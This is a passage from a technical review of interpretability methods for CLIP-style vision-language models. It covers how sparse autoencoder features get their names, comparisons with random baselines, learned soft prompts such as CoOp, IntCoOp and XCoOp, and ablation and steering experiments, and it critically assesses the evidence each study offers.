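$$\lambda_1\lVert \Delta r-W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta s\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k\,:\,s_k^0=0}\lvert s_k^{\text{new}}\rvert ,$$

where $p$ is the number of features and $s_k^0$ is the original strength of feature $k$. The first term penalises changes that the features can't express. The second penalises features that were inactive for that image before, so the model has to adjust the strengths of the ones it already had. In the team's illustration, a fire truck that CLIP mistook for a pickup truck gets more weight on "ladder" and less on "red paint". On ImageNet and related test sets, SAE-FT was at least as accurate as the best earlier methods.

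### Where the names come from

An SAE numbers its features and does not name them, so the words again come from outside the model. Rao and colleagues use the nearest text vector. For each feature, they compare its direction $p_k$ with CLIP's text embeddings of 20,000 common English words and choose

$$\text{name}_k=\arg\max_{\text{word}}\ \cos\big(p_k,\,g(\text{word})\big).$$

They reason that $p_k$ is what the SAE would add to the embedding if only feature $k$ were active, and that CLIP was trained to place images near matching texts. Features named this way include "turquoise", "striped", "smiling" and "asleep", and the images that activate "asleep" most strongly show several species of sleeping animal. The team chose its examples from features whose directions lay close to the text embeddings of their names.

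This procedure always returns a word, even when none fits. Among 20,000 random directions in a space of 512 dimensions, the one nearest to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.18 with it. CLIP's word vectors are not random, so the figure for them would differ. Still, a name is of little use unless its cosine is well above what a meaningless direction would get.

In a user study, the team sampled features whose directions had high, intermediate and low cosines with their names. Participants saw the images from three datasets that activated each feature most strongly, and judged whether the images had something in common and whether the name described it. The SAE's features were more consistent than CLIP's neurons, but image consistency and name accuracy both declined as the cosine fell. Rao and colleagues think a larger vocabulary would help. That is plausible for features with consistent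 images but poor names, though it wouldn't help where the images have nothing in common.

The other approach is to show the images that most activate a feature to a model that can describe them. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, found that asking for a name directly often produced poor descriptions. They got better ones by having one model describe each image with everything masked except the regions that activated the feature, then having a language model look for what the descriptions had in common. They studied features of Qwen2.5-VL (a model that answers questions about images) rather than CLIP. Some features still mixed meanings, including one for a park bench that also activated on grass.

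A feature's strongest images show what activates it, which depends on the encoder, while the nearest text shows which words its decoder direction resembles. The two methods can therefore give the same feature different names. For example, a feature could respond to pictures of beaches and push the embedding towards "holiday". The direction matters more for explaining why CLIP preferred one class, since it determines the feature's effect on the score, but the images matter more for saying what CLIP detected in the picture. An explanation such as "striped contributed 0.004" needs a name that fits both what activates the feature and the direction in which it pushes the embedding.

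### Predicting activations from a name

A feature's name is a testable hypothesis about what activates it. If "branches" is right, someone who knows only the name should be able to predict which parts of a new picture will activate the feature. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) turned this test into an automated score for vision models, adapting a method from research on language models.

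They trained SAEs on patches of images, divided each image into a grid of 16 squares and had a captioning model describe every square. For each feature, they gave a language model the captions and activations for five of the images that activated it most strongly, and the model proposed a name. The model then used that name to predict the feature's activations in ten other images from their captions alone. Five of these images activated the feature strongly and five were random. The naming score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. When they shuffled the captions, the score in one setting dropped from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depended on the content of the images.

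In a small human check, sixteen people performed the same task for two features, "branches" and "water". Across 14 images, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The language model predicted the activations better than the people did, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for "branches" and 0.88 against 0.63 for "water".

The main experiment covered 27 combinations of three SAE designs, three vision models (including SigLIP, a CLIP-style model) and three datasets. The SAEs explained between 89 and 99 per cent of the variance, but their average naming scores were only between 0.02 and 0.43, so good reconstruction evidently doesn't ensure that features are easy to name.

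The team also compared the naming score with six common measures of SAE quality. Only three pairs of measures had correlations stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, and all three involved sparsity and the geometry of the learned directions. Two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what the theory behind SAEs predicts. The monosemanticity score and the naming score were unrelated, although both are supposed to capture interpretability. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind is enough to verify that features are interpretable.

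That conclusion is probably right, but some of the missing correlations have more mundane explanations. One measure was at its maximum in 23 of the 27 combinations, so it varied too little to correlate with anything. The monosemanticity scores were also strangely low, between 0.0004 and 0.106, and the sparsest SAE design had the lowest score in all nine pairings of model and dataset, whereas Pach and colleagues had found that sparser SAEs scored higher. Dividing by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, as in the printed formula, would produce this pattern. If the scores were calculated that way, the comparison is weak evidence about the monosemanticity score as its inventors used it.

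A low naming score doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is bad either. The captions may leave out the detail that activates it, or the language model may produce a poor name. The team acknowledges that errors can accumulate across these steps.

### Comparing features with human labels

Researchers can also test names against images that people have already labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for CLIP and DINOv2, using the 312 bird attributes in CUB and the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They started from each human label and looked for features that were active for the same images, instead of naming each feature.

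The study compared two ways of matching features to labels. One picks the single best feature for each label. The other builds a group of up to three features, adding at each step the one that best covers the labelled images not yet covered. The group counts as active if any of its features is active. Groups matched the labels better than single features in every SAE design tested. Without a tight limit on group size, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five features, though a few needed over ten. A list that gives one feature for "striped belly" may therefore show only part of how the SAE represents that attribute.

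Even the groups did much worse than linear classifiers trained directly on CLIP's embeddings to recognise each attribute. The embeddings therefore contain attribute information that the SAE's features don't isolate. If a feature list omits an attribute, that is no evidence that CLIP didn't encode it.

Some of the mismatches show how a reasonable name can be wrong:

| Human label | What the strongest images showed |
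|---|---|
| Orange upperparts | Orange birds, mostly with the orange on the underparts |
| Sports ball | Tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball |
| Purple underparts | None of the four birds had them |

The problem with the orange feature resembles CLIP's difficulty in attaching colours to objects. Purple underparts are rare in CUB, so learning a feature for them would have done little to reduce the SAE's training loss.

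A match between a feature and a label could still come from things that occur together, such as tennis courts and balls. To separate them, the team used an image-editing model to create pairs of pictures that were meant to differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, a bird changed one attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one. In 2,534 pairs, one kind of object disappeared from a scene. If the matched features are right, those for "spotted" should become active and those for "plain" should become inactive. The score is

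$$\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change in whether the matched group is active, from −1 to 1. A perfect result for the birds would be 2. For the scenes, where nothing is added, it would be 1.

SAEs that agreed better with the labels did not always respond better to the edits. For top-k SAEs trained on birds, agreement with the labels improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, three of the four SAE designs also responded worse at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend SAEs of moderate size. This advice may not apply to SAEs trained on more data, because the bird dataset, CUB, has only about 6,000 training photographs, while the largest SAE has 4,096 features. With DINOv2, the decline was also milder, and one design improved with size.

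The edits also affected groups matched to attributes that should have stayed the same. For the birds, these groups changed state 21 per cent of the time. If that average covers all of the roughly 310 other attributes, changing one attribute would appear to change about 65 others, though the team calls the rate low. The editing model may have caused some of these changes, since a blind recheck rejected about one in ten of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter. Whatever the cause, a reader comparing the two feature lists would see many differences besides the intended one.

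### Comparing features with random ones

To test whether meaningless features can also score high, Klotz and colleagues repeated their measurements with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The match with human labels dropped clearly and the response to edits fell almost to zero, but the monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, hardly changed. They acknowledge that the score's inventors designed it for single features, not whole SAEs, but the result still means that a good average is no evidence of successful training.

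The most thorough random baselines come from work on language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with one part held at or near random values, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B for their main experiments. One version froze the feature directions at random values. Another froze the encoder at random values, so training could not change which patterns a feature responded to. A "soft" version let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or more.

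These handicapped SAEs performed about as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated test of feature descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting a concept such as sentiment from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing a fact in the model's output by editing features.

The soft version, which produced some of the closest matches, is less random than it sounds because it leaves plenty of room for learning. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. The strictly random versions did worse on several tests. With random directions, editing scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training, and the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. But the strictly random versions still matched full training on some of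 the concept predictions, perhaps because a few of 70,000 features will fit almost any concept by chance.

The team also built artificial data with known features. Each vector had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features drawn from a set of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as is realistic, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the top-k design recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were common. If the same holds for CLIP, the SAE could reconstruct an embedding well but miss a rare field mark that is decisive for identifying a bird.

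Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs trained on a model with random weights had reconstruction and naming scores similar to those for the trained model. They write that high average naming scores alone don't guarantee that the features reflect what a model has learned.

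Korznikov and colleagues say their results criticise how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. Some evidence from vision models supports SAEs. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for features of DINOv2 that were active for almost exactly the ImageNet classes in one broader category, such as whales or woodwind instruments. They found 479 among the SAE features, 6 among the same number of random vectors and none among the model's neurons. The SAE features clearly did better than random vectors, although 479 is only about 0.1 per cent of the features they examined.

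The fixed-direction test would be especially informative for features named by their nearest text. Those names depend entirely on the features' directions, so an SAE with random directions should get worthless names. If people judged them nearly as good as a trained SAE's names, the naming method would have a serious problem.

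## Trained prompts, guided by attributes or decomposed afterwards

Every prompt discussed so far was text, including meaningless text such as "jmhj". Many people who adapt CLIP to a new task instead train the prompt on labelled images, which produces a list of numbers that need not correspond to any sentence. To try to relate these numbers to words, some researchers tie the prompt to attributes during training, and others train it without that constraint and then decompose it.

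### Prompts made of numbers

CLIP's text encoder starts by looking up a vector of 512 numbers for each word or word fragment, from a vocabulary of 49,152. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, replaced the words around the class name with vectors that training can adjust. Their method, Context Optimization (CoOp), uses prompts of the form

$$t_c=[v_1][v_2]\dots[v_M][\text{class } c],$$

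where $M$ is usually 16, so the prompt has 8,192 adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers to raise the probability of the correct class and leaves both encoders as they were. The vectors can end up anywhere in the 512-dimensional space, and only 49,152 points in that space are words.

With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 percentage points on average over 11 datasets, and by more than 45 on satellite images. But *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CoOp's trained vectors work poorly for classes in the same dataset that were left out of training.

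In CoOp's main version, all classes share the same prompt vectors. These vectors can't encode a description specific to strawberries, because they are also used for raspberries. They can only change how the text encoder processes each class name. CoOp also has a version with separate vectors for each class, which could in principle encode a description.

### Why the nearest words are not a translation

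The obvious way to read a trained prompt is to find the word closest to each of its vectors. When Zhou and colleagues did this, a few of the words suited the task, but together they made no sense. For a dataset of pets, they found "fluffy", "paw" and "snuggle", but also "cart", "harlan" and "asteroid". For food they found "enjoyed" and "nytimes", and for ImageNet "potd" and "marvelcomics".

The nearest word may also be far away. "Fluffy" was 1.6 away from its vector, whereas the random vectors that training started from were only about 0.45 long.

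When the team started training from "a photo of a" instead of random numbers, the words nearest to the trained prompt were mostly still "a photo of a". Accuracy averaged 72.65 per cent from either starting point, so a prompt that reads as gibberish can work as well as one that reads as "a photo of a". Both do much better than the actual words "a photo of a", which means the nearest words don't show what training added.

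*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) also reports that the words nearest to the trained vectors stayed close to the starting words. When the researchers left the class name out of the query, the trained vectors moved close to those of image patches showing the class. The trained vectors apparently encoded the class in place of the missing name, but their nearest words did not reflect this.

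Many different prompts solve the same task, which would remain a problem even with a better translation method. In *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases*, Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues (2026) wrote CoOp's prompt as a product of two smaller matrices and found that prompts from separate training runs overlapped only weakly. Fixing one of the matrices at random values did not reduce accuracy.

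Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how far this freedom goes, using the language model GPT-2. They trained prompts to solve a task while staying close to a text of their choice, by minimising

$$\text{task loss}+\gamma\cdot\text{distance from the chosen text}.$$

The 62 texts were instructions for other tasks or random sentences. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, the words nearest to the trained prompt had a 98 per cent overlap with the chosen text, yet accuracy fell only from 92.4 to 91.9 per cent. On four of the five tasks, the overlap was at least 94 per cent and the relative loss of accuracy at most 2 per cent. With larger models, it was easier to find a working prompt close to irrelevant text.

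According to *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), there is still no reliable way to translate trained prompts for language models into ordinary language. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) found that rewarding readable text during training lowered performance.

### IntCoOp: one adjective per image

*IntCoOp* (Ghosal, Basu et al., 2024) trains the prompt to contain an attribute of the image. BLIP-2 generated the attributes, a single adjective for each training image, and was usually given the image's class. For a tree frog, it generated "green". Other labels are less convincing, such as "affluent" for a satellite image and "ruined" for an aircraft.

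BLIP-2 can't be asked the same question about a new image, because the class is then unknown. IntCoOp therefore trains a small network $A$ to predict the adjective's vector from the image embedding $f(x)$, and places the prediction just before the class name:

$$t_c(x)=[h_1(x)]\dots[h_M(x)]\,[A(f(x))]\,[\text{class } c].$$

The other vectors, $h_1$ to $h_M$, also depend on the image. Training minimises

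$$L=L_{\text{class}}+4\,L_{\text{attr}}+4\,L_{\text{reg}}.$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss. $L_{\text{attr}}$ is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the vector of BLIP-2's adjective. $L_{\text{reg}}$ is the average distance between the text encoder's output for the correct class's trained prompt and its outputs for 80 ordinary sentences containing the adjective and the class name.

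The same predicted adjective goes into the prompt for every class. For a picture of a tree frog, CLIP compares "green tree frog" with "green flamingo" and "green strawberry". The adjective can still affect the result, since green suits a frog better than a flamingo, but "green" on its own doesn't explain why CLIP chose "tree frog".

As one of two main pieces of evidence that the prompts are interpretable, Ghosal and colleagues report that the predicted vector has a high cosine similarity with the vector of BLIP-2's adjective on test images. This suggests that $A$ learned to imitate BLIP-2, although the cosine similarity with unrelated adjectives is also needed for comparison. The similarity doesn't show what the text encoder does with the vector.

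The other evidence comes from swapping adjectives between classes before training, so that a cheese pizza became a "green pizza". On ImageNet, the harmonic mean of accuracy on trained and new classes fell from 74.3 to 63.3 per cent, lower than the 70.2 for CLIP without any further training. The attribute labels clearly matter to training, but the drop doesn't show that correct adjectives decide the predictions. $L_{\text{reg}}$ pulls the class vectors towards sentences containing the adjective, so false adjectives give the model a false target. A more direct test would keep the trained model and replace only the predicted adjective, to see which predictions change.

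IntCoOp's accuracy is inconclusive too, because the method also adds trainable vectors to the image encoder. Over ten datasets, it averaged 80.75 per cent on the same measure, compared with 73.40 for CoOp. Without the added vectors, but with the attribute network still in place, it averaged 75.89.

### XCoOp: clinical descriptions

Bie, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *XCoOp*, applied a similar idea to medical images. They wrote a clinical description for each disease, using experts' labels for two sets of skin images and GPT-4's answers for chest X-rays. The one for melanoma mentions an "irregular pigment network" and a "blue-whitish veil". Each disease also has its own trained prompt. If $V_d$ is the prompt for disease $d$ and $Q_k$ the description of disease $k$, training raises

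$$\frac{e^{\cos(Q_d,V_d)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(Q_k,V_d)/\tau}}.$$

XCoOp applies this both to the word vectors that enter the text encoder and to the vectors that come out.

The formula rewards a prompt for being closer to its own disease's description than to the others. The descriptions contain the disease names, so a prompt could get closer through the name alone and ignore the pigment network and the veil. This possibility is clearer in *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (Sang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), where the "concepts" for textures and pets are templates built around the class name, such as the name followed by "surface pattern". The paper presents the method as a way to limit overfitting, not as an explanation.

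Bie and colleagues report that XCoOp's prompts are closer to the clinical descriptions than two other methods' prompts, with an average distance of 1.10 compared with 1.98 and 3.01. This is expected, because only XCoOp trains its prompts to be close to those descriptions.

They also tested faithfulness by replacing the clinical text with random words, general text or altered concepts, and found that diagnosis of skin lesions could get worse. They conclude that the clinical knowledge "faithfully explains the model's decisions". But the diagnosis uses only the trained prompts, so the clinical text can affect it only through training. The result therefore shows that better text can produce a better model, but not that the model diagnosed a particular lesion by its blue-whitish veil.

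### Whether closeness to an attribute shows its use

IntCoOp and XCoOp both add a term to the classification loss that rewards closeness to a chosen text, as Khashabi and colleagues did with irrelevant text. A prompt's closeness to "blue-whitish veil" is therefore weak evidence that it works by detecting such a veil. Khashabi and colleagues studied a language model, and CLIP may constrain prompts more, but measuring the distance again can't rule the problem out.

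Closeness after the text encoder is more informative, since CLIP compares that vector directly with the image. But two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.98 are still 0.2 apart, so their scores for some image could differ by up to 0.2, and the gap between CLIP's top two classes is often only a few hundredths.

### TextRefiner: visual features without names

In *TextRefiner*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take the extra detail from CLIP's own image encoder instead of a language model. During training, TextRefiner collects the vectors of image patches in a store with a fixed number of entries. It assigns each patch vector to the most similar entry and moves that entry slightly towards it. The researchers hope that one entry will come to represent, for example, black and white stripes. Each class's text vector then receives a weighted mixture of the entries, with more weight on those it resembles.

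On 11 datasets, adding TextRefiner to CoOp raised the harmonic mean of accuracy on trained and new classes from 71.66 to 76.94 per cent. Accuracy on new classes rose from 63.2 to 74.3 per cent, about the same as CLIP without trained prompts (74.2), while accuracy on trained classes fell from 82.7 to 79.7. The method therefore seems mainly to prevent CoOp from reducing accuracy on new classes. The team also cut CoOp's training from 200 passes through the data to 10, which could account for part of the improvement.

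Xie and colleagues measured accuracy and speed but did not name the entries. TextRefiner uses the model's internals but produces no explanation. Someone could try to name each entry from its patches, as is done with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### Decomposing the prompt after training

Kamiya and colleagues describe the result of prompt training without changing the training itself. Their method, PromptSpLiCE, applies SpLiCE to the text vector of each class before and after training, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words from image captions. They trained CoOp on 11 datasets with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, starting from "A photo of a" and the class name.

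On average, only 1.6 of a class's ten highest-weighted words were still in the top ten after training, while 6.8 had dropped below rank 100. For the satellite class "annual crop land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out, while "defend" and "baseman" rose. Other classes kept sensible words. The class for a Fiat car model kept "fiat" and "convertible", though "poles" and "typewriter" rose. The class "videostore" kept "dvd", "store" and "cinema".

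The list can change without a change in what the prompt does. Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge that some of the turnover may come from related words replacing each other in the fit rather than from CoOp. Decomposing prompts from two training runs with equal accuracy would give a baseline for how much the lists vary.

The lists are also only a small part of the fit. Reaching a cosine of 0.98 with the trained prompt took about 450 words, and the team didn't test whether the top ten preserve the predictions. As calculated above, the decision could differ even at a cosine of 0.98.

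"Baseman" also rose for the texture class "lined", although the team trained the prompts for textures and satellite images separately. The word may reflect something common to trained prompts rather than a property of farmland. If it rose equally for every class in a dataset, it might have little effect on which class CLIP predicts. Decomposing the difference between two class vectors would be a better guide to the decision than decomposing each vector separately.

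Kamiya and colleagues offer a geometric reason why sensible words need not gain weight. Let $z$ be the class vector, $\hat f$ the image vector and $c_j$ the vector of word $j$, all of length 1. A small increase in the word's weight changes the class score in proportion to

$$\hat f\cdot c_j-(\hat f\cdot z)(z\cdot c_j).$$

If the word points the same way as the class vector, then $c_j=z$ and the expression is zero. "Farmland" is already close to the prompt for cropland, so increasing its weight would hardly change the score. A less related word can change the score more if its direction suits the images. This is only an intuition, because CoOp adjusts the vectors that enter the text encoder, not the weights of words.

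The lists changed more on datasets where CoOp improved accuracy more (correlation 0.64). The team calls this result exploratory because it covers 11 datasets and satellite images are an extreme case, where accuracy rose by 60 points.

### Following the image features through training

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked at the image encoder instead. They studied MaPLe, which adds trained vectors to both encoders and leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged. CoOp would have been unsuitable because it doesn't affect the image encoder.

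PatchSAE, a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features, takes its input from the second-to-last layer of the image encoder (ViT-B/16). It processes each image patch separately, so it can show where a feature is active, for example on a dog's nose.

To test whether the features matter, the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and switched features on or off. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 68.25 per cent with the original activations, 64.82 with all features on and 0.1, or chance level, with all of them off. Switching off the features most often active for a class reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of random features. The features therefore carry information that CLIP uses to tell classes apart. Keeping only a class's own features is a less reliable test, because the features are chosen using the true class, and that choice may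 itself reveal the answer.

Lim and colleagues then compared the most active features of each class before and after MaPLe's training, and found them nearly the same. On flowers, accuracy on the trained classes rose from 56 to 88 per cent, but an average of only 0.01 features per class moved from low to high activity. When they kept the same number of features in both models, MaPLe classified more accurately. They conclude that training mostly connects existing features to the right classes and seldom creates new ones.

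That conclusion depends on what PatchSAE can detect. It was trained on the original CLIP, so it may miss directions that appear only after adaptation. Repeating the masking test with an autoencoder trained on MaPLe gave consistent results, which makes this less worrying. The comparison counts the patches where a feature exceeds a threshold, so it can miss changes in how strongly the feature activates. It also can't detect changes in the encoder's last layer.

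### Why the two decompositions seem to disagree

PromptSpLiCE shows that most of the top words are replaced, while PatchSAE shows that most of the top features remain. The table compares the two on five datasets, and its PatchSAE columns use the classes that MaPLe was trained on.

| Dataset | Top ten words kept (Kamiya and colleagues) | Features highly active before and after (Lim and colleagues) | Features that became highly active (Lim and colleagues) |
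|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Satellite images | 0.3 | 6.90 | 4.10 |
| Textures | 0.8 | 8.85 | 1.68 |
| Flowers | 1.9 | 10.81 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet | 1.9 | 11.05 | 0.12 |
| Pets | 3.1 | 11.11 | 0.24 |

The two results are compatible, because they describe different encoders and different training methods. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the text vectors of strawberry and raspberry, and mark the values after training with a prime. The change in strawberry's lead is

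$$\hat f'\cdot\Delta'-\hat f\cdot\Delta=\hat f\cdot(\Delta'-\Delta)+(\hat f'-\hat f)\cdot\Delta'.$$

The first term on the right comes from changes in the text vectors, and the second from changes in the image vector. With CoOp, the second term is exactly zero, so all its gains come from using the same image features differently, regardless of PromptSpLiCE's words. With MaPLe, both terms can contribute. PatchSAE's results suggest that the image features changed little on most datasets, but they don't measure how much each term added to the lead.

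PatchSAE and PromptSpLiCE both found the largest changes on satellite images, followed by textures. For satellite images, some of the new PatchSAE features that Lim and colleagues examined were related to the class, whereas PromptSpLiCE returned the unrelated words "defend" and "baseman". Kamiya and colleagues suggest that their vocabulary may have too few words for satellite scenes. PatchSAE doesn't need a vocabulary, but someone still has to name its features.

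## What happens when an attribute or a feature is changed

To find out whether a word or feature affects a prediction, someone has to change it and measure the result, because comparing lists of words or features before and after training doesn't show this. The result means different things depending on where they make the change.

| Change | What it alters | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Edit an attribute list | The text vector of the class | The image embedding |
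| Replace an attention head's direct contribution | One term in the sum that makes up the image embedding | Everything else the network computed |
| Delete a word from a SpLiCE list | The embedding rebuilt from words | CLIP's own embedding |
| Set an SAE feature in a middle layer | The activations there and in later layers | The earlier layers |
| Edit the photograph | Possibly every layer of the image encoder | The text vectors |

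Only the edits in the last two rows can change what the image encoder computes afterward. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that an SAE edit can apply to selected patches of an image, whereas an edit to a concept bottleneck model changes a score for the whole image in the model's last concept layer.

### Editing the attribute list

Menon and Vondrick tested whether people can correct their classifier by rewriting its attribute lists. They added "wedding" to the ImageNet classes and collected 40 wedding photographs, ten each from West Africa, China, Japan and northern India. Both CLIP and the attribute classifier favoured Western weddings, and GPT-3's list for "wedding" included a groom in a tuxedo. For each tradition, Menon and Vondrick wrote a version of the list that replaced the Western details, so "tuxedo" became "dashiki" for West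 Africa. A photograph counted as a wedding if its average score on any of the five lists, including the original, was higher than its score for every other class. They report that the classifier with the added lists recognised the weddings significantly more accurately than CLIP did.

The rule for combining the lists guarantees part of any gain from the edits. The score for "wedding" is the highest of five averages, so adding the new lists can't lower it or turn a correct answer on these photographs into a wrong one. A test on weddings alone also can't detect other photographs that the new lists cause CLIP to mislabel as weddings. Repeating the test with four added lists about irrelevant clothing would show how much the dashiki and the kimono contributed.

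In the experiment, editing a list changes the score because the classifier averages over it. In the waffle example, deleting "grid pattern" lowers waffle's score from 0.300 to 0.290, and deleting "round shape" raises it to 0.310. These changes would be the same if "grid pattern" had scored high because of a word printed on the plate. The image embedding stays fixed throughout, so the edits give control over the classifier but can't explain what the image encoder responded to. Being able to correct a classifier in plain words is still useful.

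### Removing the heads that track location

Gandelsman and colleagues intervened on the image side, using Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and CLIP often fails when the background doesn't match the bird. The team used TextSpan's descriptions to pick out the heads that seemed to track places, then replaced each head's direct contribution to the embedding with its average. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

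| Model | Original | Location heads replaced | Best of five random sets replaced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

Removing the location heads improved results more than the control did in all three models, which is good evidence that these heads contribute to the error. But in ViT-B/16, removing a random set of heads produced more than half of the gain, so an improvement alone doesn't show that the heads' labels are right.

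The results for all four combinations of bird and background are more informative. If the heads carry information about the background, removing them should raise accuracy when bird and background conflict, and should leave it unchanged or lower it when they match. Balasubramanian and colleagues also removed components from CLIP and reported results for every combination. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after removal.

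| Bird and background | ViT-L/14 (Gandelsman and colleagues) | ViT-H/14 (Gandelsman and colleagues) | CLIP (Balasubramanian and colleagues) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 | 92.0 → 81.4 |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 50.7 → 74.6 |
| Landbird on water | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 53.4 → 74.4 |
| Landbird on land | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 | 94.8 → 85.7 |

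The last column fits the prediction best. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points in both conflicting groups and fell by about 10 in both matching ones, so CLIP had been using the background, which had helped it in the matching groups. Balasubramanian and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in four other vision transformers. In a fifth, accuracy in the matching groups stayed the same.

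In ViT-L/14, the ablation removed only part of the background's influence. Accuracy on landbirds was 47 points higher on land than on water before the ablation, and still 22 points higher afterwards. In ViT-H/14, accuracy rose for landbirds on both backgrounds, while for waterbirds it fell on water by about as much as it rose on land. The ablation therefore seems to have pushed predictions towards "landbird" as well as reducing the effect of the background.

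A mislabeled head can also pass this test. If a head labeled "location" actually encodes the association between background and bird that *Debiasing CLIP* describes, removing it could still improve accuracy on Waterbirds.

### Deleting words from a SpLiCE list

Bhalla and colleagues removed "glasses" and "eyewear" from the word lists for the celebrity faces in CelebA by setting the weights of those words to zero. With embeddings rebuilt from the remaining words, accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent for detecting glasses, but only from 97 to 96 per cent for gender. With trained linear classifiers, accuracy fell from 88 to 59 per cent for glasses and from 89 to 85 per cent for gender.

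On Waterbirds, they deleted "bamboo", "hiking" and every term containing "forest", including "rainforest". A linear classifier then recognised 60 per cent of waterbirds on land, up from 48, while its accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98 to 97 per cent. They reported no results for birds on water, so we can't check all four groups as we can for the attention heads.

These deletions change the embedding that SpLiCE rebuilt, not CLIP's original embedding. They show that the words mattered to a classifier working from the rebuilt embedding. The original could contain more information about glasses in the part that the words did not reproduce.

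The effect of deleting a word also depends on how the fit happened to divide the weights. In the earlier example, the best fit gave "sofa" and "couch" a weight of 0.40 each. Deleting "sofa" leaves a vector that points in almost the same direction, so the word seems not to matter. If the fit had put all the weight on "sofa", deleting it would leave nothing. Bhalla and colleagues reduced this problem by deleting several related words together.

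### Steering CLIP with SAE features

An SAE makes it possible to change one feature in the middle of the network and let the later layers process the result. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, did this for CLIP ViT-B/32, using SAEs with 49,152 features. They recorded the probability that CLIP gave each of 5,000 words for an image, set one feature to a fixed strength in every patch, and recorded the probabilities again. Let $P_i(v)$ be the probability of word $v$ for image $i$ before the change and $\tilde P_i(v)$ the probability after it. For $N$ images, the steerability of feature $f$ is

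$$S_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_v\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2 .$$

If no word was likely at first and steering spreads all the probability equally over $n$ words, the score is about $1/n$. A feature counted as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which in this case means fewer than about ten words.

Of 12,000 features sampled from layer 11, 1,322 (11 per cent) were steerable. About 100 of these moved essentially all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". Another feature spread it over words related to helicopters. Many features had almost no effect, or scattered the probability over hundreds or thousands of words. The score counts words regardless of their meaning, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would also score well.

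The layer's own neurons were steerable about as often as the SAE's features, 10 to 15 per cent of the time in the deeper layers. The SAE's advantage is that it has far more features than the layer has neurons. In a sample of a quarter of each, steering features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering neurons reached about 50. The sample contained about 12,000 features but only 192 neurons, which works out at one word for every 22 features and one for every four neurons. The typical feature is therefore not a better control than the typical neuron.

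Joseph and colleagues also took features that were more active, on average, when a misleading cue was present and set them to zero. On CelebA, where hair colour can mislead a classifier of gender, removing features for blond hair raised accuracy in the worst group from 77.8 to at most 81.1 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a group of 180 photographs, in which case the gain would be only six photographs. On Waterbirds, removing features from the best of twelve layers raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4 to 24.6 per cent, and seven layers showed no gain. When accuracy in the other groups was allowed to fall by up to four percentage points, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7 per cent on CelebA and 36.6 per cent on Waterbirds.

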